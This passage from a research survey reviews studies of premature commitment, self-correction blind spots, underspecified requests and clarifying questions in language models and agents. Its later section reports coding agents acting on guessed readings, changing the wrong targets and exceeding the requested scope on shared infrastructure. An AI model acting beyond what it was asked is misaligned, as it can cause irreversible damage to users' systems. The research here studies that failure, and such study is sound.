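Their second result fits the idea of premature commitment better, because it concerns evidence that the model had and didn't use. They replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how much the probabilities of the answer options changed. At the end of the trace, the real image raised the probability of the right option by 7.4 points and that of the wrong one by only 1.5, but the wrong one was still more likely. They then left the written reasoning unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention from its own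 text to the image while it wrote the answer. Depending on the test, this corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of the wrong answers and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the right ones wrong. So the model's own text outweighed the image in some of these errors, but most of the errors remained after the change.

### One trace under several definitions

Rates from 1% to 34% are hard to compare because the studies define commitment differently. Here is an invented trace that ends on option B, which is wrong:

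| Part of the trace written | Continuations that end in B | Leading option if forced to answer now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | A, with 30% |
| A quarter | 40% | B, with 35% |
| Half | 60% | B, with 40% |
| Three quarters | 85% | B, with 60% |
| All | 100% | B, with 98% |

Under the rule Pan and colleagues used, the model commits prematurely, a quarter of the way through the trace. Du and colleagues would call the trace a gradual climb, with a value that first becomes high at three quarters. Scalena and colleagues place their boundary at the largest rise in confidence, which comes in the last quarter. The 88% threshold from the yes-or-no tests also puts commitment at the end.

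*Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the point where the model, if forced to answer, is already correct. A trace that never yields the correct answer therefore counts as uncommitted, even if the model holds the same wrong answer from its first line. This definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to train models to stop writing once they have the right answer, but it can't identify when a model fixes on a wrong one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model would answer correctly if asked now from whether its answer stays correct at every later point, which such definitions can conflate. A lucky guess halfway through a trace meets the first condition but may not meet the second.

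Some studies infer commitment from the text alone. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a medical model had failed to deliver a usable diagnosis in its first response, mostly because it ran out of tokens. They extracted the last diagnosis asserted in each unfinished trace, then had the model complete its answer. The completed answer matched that diagnosis in 58 of 75 cases (77%) before reinforcement learning and 67 of 75 (89%) after it. These rates suggest a strong attachment to the stated diagnosis, but they fall to 62% and 71% when the 18 and 19 further failures with no clear assertion are included. The model may also have revised its diagnosis many times before asserting it near the end of a long trace.

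All of these definitions track the answer. To measure commitment to a reading, a researcher would have to sort the continuations by their reading of the problem, which for the dinner bill means by the number of diners assumed. This would be easier with altered puzzles, because the answer alone often shows which reading a continuation is based on. Du and colleagues used standard mathematics problems, where nearly all continuations probably share the same reading and differ in the working.

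## Planted errors and failed self-correction

Resampling shows when an answer becomes fixed, but not why the model did not correct the mistake behind it. The model may lack the knowledge to recognize the mistake, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui's Self-Correction Bench separates these explanations by planting the same error in two places.

### One error, two speakers

In one version of a test item, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and then says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply already contains the wrong answer, as if the model had just written it. The model then continues the reply. In the printed example, the model corrected the user at some length but ended its reply without correcting the error in its own text.

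Tsui defines the blind spot by comparing how often the model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) ÷ P(correct | error in the user's message).

A model that repairs its own errors and the user's equally often scores 0, and one that never repairs its own errors scores 1. A negative score means that the model repairs its own errors more often.

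The benchmark has three sets of items. The first contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as C for the letter after A. For the second, GPT-4.1 planted one mistake in each of 1,313 solutions to school word problems. The third has 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with errors that language models made unprompted. Fourteen open models, all without extended reasoning, had an average blind spot of 64.5%.

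Tsui could also run the test on two of Anthropic's closed models. These are their results, in per cent:

| Model | Items | Right after the user's error | Right after its own error | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82.2 | 69.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word problems | 88.4 | 32.8 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder mathematics | 38.2 | 8.0 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7 | 42.7 | 57.2 |
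| Claude Sonnet 4 | Word problems | 97.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder mathematics | 87.7 | 57.6 | 34.4 |

The average blind spot is 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the model repairs few errors in either version. On the harder mathematics, for example, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of its own, which gives a blind spot of 89%.

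Claude Sonnet 4's result on the trivial questions is the strangest in the table, since it plainly knew the answers. Part of the explanation may be that a reply like "The answer is 3" is already complete, so the model will most likely stop there. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply anyway. Some of the blind spot therefore probably comes from models stopping after a finished answer rather than from looking at an error and missing it.

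### What "Wait" does

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted error, without further training. Averaged over the three sets, the 14 models' accuracy after their own errors rose from 29% to 75%, and the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on the word problems from 18% to about 61%, compared with 80% for "Wait".

Adding the word "Wait" cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to repair most of these errors. The word makes a model unlikely to stop there, and in training text, a writer who says "wait" has usually noticed something wrong. Tsui argues that ordinary models seldom write the word themselves because their training examples seldom contain it. In most of the collections of sample answers that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant, the typical example has no such word, and 95% have at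 most one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example has 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People who write or rate sample answers prefer polished ones, so those answers rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it.

To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B briefly on 5,306 reasoning traces. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%, and on the word problems it repaired 36.3% of its own errors, up from 1.9%. Over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a habit of rechecking rather than new knowledge. The blind spot also shrank a little because the model repaired fewer of the user's errors on the same problems, 55.6% instead of 65.2%.

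These results do not show that adding "Wait" to everything would help, because every item contains an error. In the earlier calculation, p, the chance of starting right, is therefore zero, and the chance of spoiling a right answer has no effect on the score. In the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, most of GPT-4's first answers were right, and telling it to review them made it do worse.

Tsui also looked for the cause in the models' activations, taking the average difference between the two versions at the last token of the error. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations in the direction of this difference, towards their state when the user made the error, raised its repair rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works by a different mechanism.

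### Reasoning models and the blind spot

Reasoning models have a small blind spot or none. When an error was planted in its own output, DeepSeek V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model R1. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with thinking off and 89.4% with thinking on, although both modes use the same weights. QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" in about three-quarters of the word problems and harder mathematics problems.

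This is good evidence that a reasoning model doesn't simply keep whatever it has already written. But a blind spot of zero means only that the model repairs its own errors as often as the user's. On the harder mathematics, DeepSeek's distilled 8B model repaired 49.1% of the user's errors and 48.9% of its own. Its blind spot is therefore only 0.5%, but it left about half of the errors in place. On contest problems, the distilled 7B model that Liao and colleagues tested repaired an even smaller share.

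The word problems could have tested something closer to a first reading, because GPT-4.1 planted misunderstandings of the problem in them, along with bad plans and calculation errors. But Tsui's main results pool all three types of mistake, so they do not show whether models correct a planted misreading as readily as a calculation error.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) traces the blind spot to the way errors spread through attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The paper treats an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. Each later generation step transforms the disturbance, and multiplying these transformations together gives one matrix. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When the matrix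 is applied repeatedly, the disturbance dies away if ρ is below 1, and some disturbances grow if ρ is above 1. The main theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then influences later predictions so much that the wrong continuation looks right.

A word such as "Wait" gives the internal state a jolt, whose relative size κ lies between 0 and 1. According to a second theorem, the model corrects itself if κ is greater than

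(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ).

This cannot be right as stated. If ρ is 1.2, the model has a blind spot, and the threshold is −0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about −0.09. Even a jolt of zero exceeds that, so the model should never have needed "Wait". The proof derives that κ must be *below* the threshold and then reverses the inequality.

The explanation also assumes that the user's error is fixed text while the model's own error is a disturbance in its internal state. In Tsui's experiment, both errors were fixed text that the researcher had inserted. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2%, but the first theorem predicts only whether there is a blind spot, not its size. The training-data account has better support, because the blind spot shrank when Tsui changed the data.

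### The Tower of Hanoi at high difficulty

Besides planting errors to test whether a model can repair them, researchers can use puzzles to observe the mistakes it makes itself. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a program can check each of them. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle and three others at increasing sizes. They extracted every candidate solution from the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recorded where in the trace it appeared and whether it was correct.

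With one to four disks, the model often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. With five to seven, wrong candidates tended to come first and the right one later. With eight or more, accuracy stayed near zero throughout the trace, and Shojaee and colleagues say the model often fixated on an early wrong attempt and wasted the rest of its tokens.

These results show failure more clearly than fixation. When a trace contains only wrong candidates, the model might have defended one of them to the end or tried ten unrelated ones, and the positions of the candidates do not distinguish these cases. Accuracy also collapsed at about the same problem size when the researchers put the correct algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. This counts against the explanation that the model commits to the wrong strategy.

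Small slips may be enough to explain much of that collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. It would finish the 31 moves for five disks 86% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 28% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks less than 1% of the time, even though it reasoned the same way at every size. A constant error rate does not explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. It also went wrong after about four moves of the river-crossing puzzle, whose three-pair version takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the models were relying partly on memory, as some did with the altered puzzles.

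The largest puzzles were also unfair to the models. Models could write at most 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens to write, the 4,095 moves for twelve disks take about 41,000, so a model that works out the list in its trace and repeats it in its answer exceeds the limit. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,600 tokens. In the river-crossing puzzle, the boat holds three people whenever there are more than three pairs. The puzzle then has no solution for six or more pairs, so a model that fails at those sizes has not made a mistake.

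Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning and that they could not look inside the closed models. They also analysed candidate solutions in the traces of only one model, from early 2025.

### Planting a commitment

In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong commitment. Their benchmark has six families of grid puzzles whose solutions a program can check. In Bridges, the solver joins numbered islands with the right number of bridges, without crossings, until all are connected. In Undead, the solver places monsters so that the number visible from each edge, partly through mirrors, matches the clues. The best of the nine models solved 24% of the hard puzzles.

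GPT-5-mini first labeled 750 traces from DeepSeek V3.2 with up to three kinds of error each. One label, premature commitment, meant that the model adopted a provably incorrect configuration and persisted with it for at least three steps. This label applied to 32% of the 455 failed traces. On Flow Free, a path-drawing puzzle where an early wrong path blocks later ones, it applied to 14% of all traces at the easy level and 48% at the hard level.

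Despite its name, this definition does not require the commitment to come early, and three steps is a short time in a search. A solver who tries a branch, reaches a contradiction after four moves and goes back has done nothing wrong, but could still get the label. So the 32% mixes ordinary trial and error with real fixation, and it does not show which commitments caused the failure.

The planting experiment addresses cause. It worked as follows:

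1. A solver program found a correct sequence of moves for each puzzle.
2. In the comparison condition, the model received roughly the first 15% of that sequence and had to finish the puzzle.
3. In the test condition, it received a sequence that went wrong at the very first move. The researchers cut this off before it openly broke a rule.

DeepSeek V3.2 solved these shares of the puzzles, in per cent:

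| Puzzle and level | Correct start | Wrong start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridges, easy | 91.7 | 93.9 |
| Bridges, medium | 82.0 | 43.0 |
| Bridges, hard | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| Bridges, all | 66.2 | 45.4 |
| Undead, easy | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Undead, medium | 44.0 | 26.0 |
| Undead, hard | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Undead, all | 44.7 | 33.3 |

A wrong start thus lowered the score by 20.8 points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead. The paper's introduction gives about 11 for both, which does not match its detailed results. On the easy Bridges puzzles, the model recovered completely. With the wrong start, it solved about half as many of the medium puzzles as it did without one, and a quarter as many of the hard ones. It seems able to abandon a bad start when it has few alternatives to search, but much less able when it has many.

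A correct start gave the model little help, so the lack of one can't explain the loss. Starting from scratch, the model solved 74.0% of Bridges puzzles and 44.0% of Undead puzzles.

Maniparambil and colleagues planted other errors and found that how often an error appears in failed traces is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Going over the same moves again appeared in 33% of failures, but planting it made no significant difference to accuracy. Illegal moves appeared in only 4%, but planting one lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead. The Undead result is less certain, since inserting random material as a control also lowered accuracy there by 9 points.

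Prompting did not prevent bad commitments. The researchers tried nine additions to the Bridges prompt, including an instruction to backtrack at a dead end and a worked example of recovery from a wrong move. Accuracy was 60% with the unchanged prompt and 61% with the best addition. With the instruction to backtrack, accuracy on hard puzzles was 28%, compared with 40% for the unchanged prompt, but with 50 puzzles per level the difference may be due to chance.

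Changing how the puzzle was written did much more. When each grid became rows of comma-separated numbers, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on Bridges rose from 74.0% to 91.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 95.3%. Many of the failures on this puzzle therefore probably began with a misread grid. A model that misreads the board can reason carefully and still persist with an impossible configuration, which would look like stubbornness in the trace. However, the same change lowered DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on Undead by 26 points.

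### Changes of direction, natural and prompted

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined over a million traces and found that those with a change of direction did worse, though we might expect them to do better if leaving a wrong start is what matters. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. Every 50 training steps, the models attempted the same test questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each trace abandoned its strategy for a different one.

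About 6.31% of the traces contained such a shift. Shifts did not become more common with training, and traces with one were generally less accurate. The researchers conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour. Difficulty may explain some of this, as with the switches that Wang and colleagues counted in R1.

They also set a stricter test for an "aha moment" like the one DeepSeek had reported. The model had to have failed the problem at every earlier checkpoint and seldom shifted on it, and its traces with a shift now had to be correct more often than its traces overall. Such cases were extremely rare. But these models are a weak test of DeepSeek's claim, because the smallest solved only 35% of the mathematics problems after training, up from 31%, and almost none of the Rush Hour puzzles. GPT-4o also judged only traces that contained a cue such as "wait", so a change of course without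 a cue was counted as no shift.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. The researchers added a sentence to the model's first answer telling it to wait and reconsider step by step, then ran the model again. They measured how uncertain the model had been by the spread of its probabilities over the next token. When it had been uncertain, the second attempt raised accuracy by 8.41 points on MATH-500 and by less on the other two tasks.

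This is compatible with the 2023 GPT-4 result because GPT-4 had few wrong answers to repair. By the earlier formula, a model that starts at 35% accuracy gains even if it repairs wrong answers at only a little over half the rate at which it spoils right ones. Selecting only the cases where the model is uncertain lowers the starting accuracy further. The gain therefore does not show that small models are better at judging their own work.

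### Inserted text and a model's own

Tsui and Maniparambil et al. both rely on text that the model did not generate. A model might check such text more carefully than its own because it is unusual, or might accept it because someone else supplied it.

Tsui took errors that three small models had made in mathematics and factual questions and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as the user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B caught 9.9% of its own errors on one set of mathematics problems, but 65.2% of the errors planted in a set of word problems. The sets differ in difficulty, though leaving out the two hardest sources of mathematics problems raised the 9.9% only to 12.4%.

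So these models mostly failed to correct real errors, even when the errors seemed to be someone else's, probably because whatever leads a model to a mistake will often lead it there again. By contrast, many of the planted errors were ones that the model would not have made and could easily see. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% figure as a result of the controlled design, not as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

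The planted commitments in TopoBench have the reverse problem, because the researchers appear to have put the wrong moves in the prompt as a partial solution to continue. In Tsui's terms, that makes the error the user's, and a request to continue implies that the start is sound. A model that builds on it may be trusting the user. Maniparambil and colleagues checked whether inserted text disturbs the model, but only with correct text. Compared with no start at all, a correct start gave similar accuracy on Undead and somewhat lower accuracy on Bridges.

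LaBoR and the altered solutions that Liao and colleagues used both have this difficulty. A cleaner test would take traces in which the model misread a problem on its own, restart the model many times from just after the misreading, and count how often it recovers. Researchers couldn't choose the error in this test, and they would need many problems that the model misreads only some of the time.

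## Requests that leave something out

Most of the problems so far contained everything needed to solve them, so a model could have found the right reading at the start. When a request leaves something out, the first reading has to be a guess, and any evidence against it may arrive later or not at all. Such requests are common. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cite an experiment in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window did so only 34% of the time. They tested what models do when the missing parts arrive one message at a time.

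### Splitting an instruction into pieces

Laban and Hayashi took 600 instructions from existing tests, each complete in a single message. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school word problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising sets of documents. GPT-4o split most of the instructions into pieces, which the researchers checked and edited.

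In one word problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. The first piece only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. For a problem like this, the conversation works as follows:

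1. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, sends the first piece, which always gives the overall aim.
2. The tested model replies however it likes. Nobody has told it that more information is coming.
3. If the reply contains an answer, a program scores it, and a right answer ends the conversation.
4. Otherwise the simulated user sends whichever remaining piece fits best, in its own words.
5. The conversation ends when the pieces run out.

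Suppose the detail about melting comes last. By then the model can work out an answer of three hours. The last piece means that 8 snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that starts the calculation again will get this, but one that patches its old answer might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and answer 4.2 hours. That leaves out the snowballs that melt while Jay makes the replacements.

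That patch is invented, but the paper describes a real conversation with a similar fault. Llama-3.1-8B had to find the total calories in some pastries. After the first message, it described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It interpreted the later messages correctly but kept updating its invented details alongside the real ones. Its final answer gave only the calories for the mini blueberry muffins, which was half of the calculation.

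### Lost ability and lost reliability

The researchers tested 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction in each setting, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations. On average, a model's score on the split instructions was 39% lower than on the complete ones. These are the results for three of the models on four of the tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Instruction | Python | Database | Tool calls | Word problems |
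| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | complete | 86.4 | 92.0 | 89.8 | 81.6 |
| o3 | split | 53.0 | 35.4 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | complete | 99.4 | 92.1 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | split | 70.9 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | complete | 96.6 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | split | 72.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 | 70.7 |

o3 and R1 reason at length but lost about as much as the average model. Rewording the requests to split them explains little of the loss, because models kept about 95% of their score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message. The rule for ending conversations favours the split setting, since a model can be wrong several times there and still score full marks. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause a loss. Translation was an exception, probably because a model can translate each new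 pair of sentences without changing the earlier ones.

Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the loss to lower reliability. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%.

These measures exaggerate the contrast when a score can only be 0 or 100, because two successes in ten runs are then enough for an aptitude of 100. If a model solves a problem every time from a complete instruction but only five times in ten from a split one, its chance of success halves. Yet its aptitude stays at 100, while its unreliability goes from 0 to 100. Still, the result shows that the models could often solve the split version on a good run, so many of the failures must depend on what the model happened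 to write along the way.

### The cost of an early answer

Laban and Hayashi think the models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers. They grouped conversations about the Python and word problems by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

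This comparison may be misleading, because a right answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured progress by the messages actually exchanged, a conversation whose first attempt was right would always fall in the last group. The groups may also contain different mixtures of the two tasks.

A better test comes from an experiment in which the simulated user ended a split conversation by repeating all of its earlier messages in one final message, and the model tried again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the list of pieces with no conversation before it. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50.4% to 66.5%, compared with 84.4% for the list alone. The final message held essentially the same information as the list, so most of the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come from the earlier exchange, including the model's own answers.

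The length of the answers fits this explanation. Correct Python programs were 27% longer when written over a split conversation than when written from a complete instruction, and the researchers suggest that the models kept parts of earlier attempts they no longer needed. But the models sometimes favoured later documents over earlier ones. In summaries written after eight rounds of documents, 20% of the citations went to documents from the last round and only 8% each to those from the second and third.

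Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this diagnosis, arguing that the loss comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than from missing ability. They report a method that reduces the loss considerably across a range of models. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since Laban and Hayashi also found that models kept most of their ability. Models also do better when everything is restated, which supports both accounts. All 15 models in the original study date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the 39% loss is a poor guide to how much current models lose.

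### Noticing a gap and carrying on

Sometimes the missing information never arrives, and the right response is to point out that it is missing. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 school word problems, so that none had a unique answer. They counted a response as declining to answer if it identified the gap and either gave no answer or asked for the missing number. They also used GPT-4o to check each paragraph of some open models' reasoning traces for doubt about whether the problem could be solved.

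| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Traces that suspected a gap | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | not measured | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | not measured | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | not measured | 44.0% |

When asked only for the value of *a*, with no other information, R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. On problems with missing information, it first expressed doubt in the second paragraph on average, but declined to answer only about one time in six. Its traces contained "maybe", "perhaps" or "might" about 45 times each, compared with about four times on the complete versions. Like Qwen3-32B on the altered puzzles, R1 often had the right idea near the start but did not act on it, so it was not stuck on a first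 reading.

Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking, but o1 declined to answer these problems more often than any other model. When the gap was obvious, as when a story about cookies ended with a question about pencils, even R1 declined 84.3% of the time. The scoring is also strict, and would probably fail a reply that stated a sensible assumption and then answered, though many users would be happy with such a reply.

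Part of the behaviour probably comes from training. Fan and colleagues briefly trained a 7B model on 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, and afterwards it wrote longer responses to word problems and declined less often. R1 had declined only 6% of those formula questions, so nearly all of the 50 examples presumably showed R1 answering a question that has no answer. The experiment shows that a model can easily learn the habit, but it doesn't establish how R1 acquired it.

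### When the guess becomes an action

In a chat, the user can reject a wrong guess, but an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, may already have deleted something by then. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when neither its wording nor its context settles what the agent should do. In one example, a user asks an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays some overdue tickets. Paying is consistent with the user's instruction, but so is rejecting the payment request or asking the user what to do.

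Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents act on such guesses. They built 69 families of tasks from the routine work of running software, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of changes to a program's code), and based them on documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools. Each family has one correct action and 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in three ways:

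- **The action.** Four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- **The target.** Four levels, from an exact name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several things.
- **The possible damage.** Two levels, with the work either on a contained system or on one that other people share.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions and 2,208 instructions altogether. The agents worked in isolated containers with confirmation prompts switched off, and a program compared the state before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed something other than what the user meant, excessive scope if the agent did more than the task needed, or both.

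The researchers tested five pairings of a model with a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. These are the rates as percentages of all runs:

| Harness and model | Acted | Correct and nothing more | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Asked a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 38.3 |
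| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

Among the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% had at least one of the two faults, the range given in the paper's abstract. Across all runs, the share was 27.0% to 46.3%.

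An unclear target did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that were correct and went no further fell from 67.9% with an exactly named target to 8.6% with the vaguest. This drop is partly due to the design, because when several branches fit the description and nobody answers questions, an agent can be right only by luck. The share of agents that acted is more informative. It fell only from about 71% to 60% as the target became vaguer, so most agents still acted on a description that fitted several branches.

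Agents that acted on an exactly named target still exceeded the scope of the request 31.4% of the time, although some of those instructions were vague in other ways. They exceeded it in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, but in only 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing or relabelling issues. Commands for shared infrastructure often affect more than the thing they name.

These runs show that agents often adopt a reading without enough evidence, which is the first step in premature commitment. They did not test whether an agent would give up its guess, because no new information arrived after the instruction.

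### Which gaps do the most harm

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gap in *AM-Bench*, using newer models including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six with something ambiguous or missing in the goal, the context or the constraints. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary (an ambiguous goal), and a sales report task no longer named the authoritative source (missing context). They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

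A run succeeded if the agent completed the intended task and kept to the constraints of the complete version. The last column, explained below, estimates what the success rate would have been if someone had answered the agents' questions. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
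| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents mostly failed to finish the intended task when the goal or context was unclear, but when constraints were unclear they could mostly still finish, though in a way the user would have forbidden. None of the runs with missing constraints counted as a success, even though agents completed slightly more tasks in them than with complete instructions. The zero success rate makes the agents look worse than they were, because they were marked against rules nobody had told them, but it does show that they seldom avoided the forbidden tools on their own.

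The low scores for unclear goals also count sensible behaviour as failure. Nobody replied to the agents, so an agent that asked what the user wanted and stopped there scored the same as one that produced the wrong file. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent had asked something and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If agents ask in 30% of runs, all of those runs fail, and the same agents succeed 80% of the time with complete instructions, the estimated gain is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 points. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

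The estimated gain averaged 15.3 points for unclear goals (24.1 when the goal was missing and 6.6 when it was ambiguous). It was about 8 points for context and 3 for constraints. The gain for constraints is small mainly because agents rarely realise there is something to ask.

These estimates assume that an agent gets every missing detail and then works as well as if it had known them from the start. The experiment with GPT-4o suggests that the second assumption is too generous, since the model did worse when the full information came after its own early attempts. But the estimates count only the gains from questions that agents asked. With three of the four harnesses, agents asked in only about one run in ten, so agents that asked more often might gain more.

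### When asking is worth it

There is a good case for guessing. Most people who ask about Anna's dinner bill expect the model to assume that she eats too, and would be annoyed if it asked. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Permission requests differ somewhat from questions about what the user meant, but the high approval rate suggests that people who face constant prompts may stop reading them. If so, an agent that asks about everything could be no safer than one that guesses.

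Let p again be the chance that the first reading is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a question that would settle the matter. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose p, the probability that the agent guesses correctly, is 0.9, and answering a question takes the user one minute. If a wrong guess means spending five minutes redrawing a chart, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so the agent should go ahead. If a wrong guess deletes a branch that takes four hours to restore, guessing wastes 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

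On this reasoning, agents should act less readily when a mistake would do more damage. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly did so, acting in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the work on a contained system and 64.0% when it placed the work on a shared one. So although many individual guesses were defensible, the agents do not seem to have weighed the risk of a mistake against the trouble of asking. They asked more often when the target was vague, probably because "which branch?" is easy to put into words.

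The harness also affects how often agents ask the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under its own company's harness but in only 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from a built-in tool for asking the user questions. If so, some of what looks like a model's overconfidence comes from the harness's design, which developers could change fairly easily.

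A question is also worth asking only if its answer would change what the agent does. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal a preference but not help the agent choose, whereas asking for the latest acceptable arrival time would settle the choice. They trained an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-4B, together with a separate controller that estimates how much each possible question would improve the result compared with continuing without asking. The controller asks a question only when its estimate is positive. On a set of travel-planning tasks, the combination beat the best alternative method by 13.2 points.

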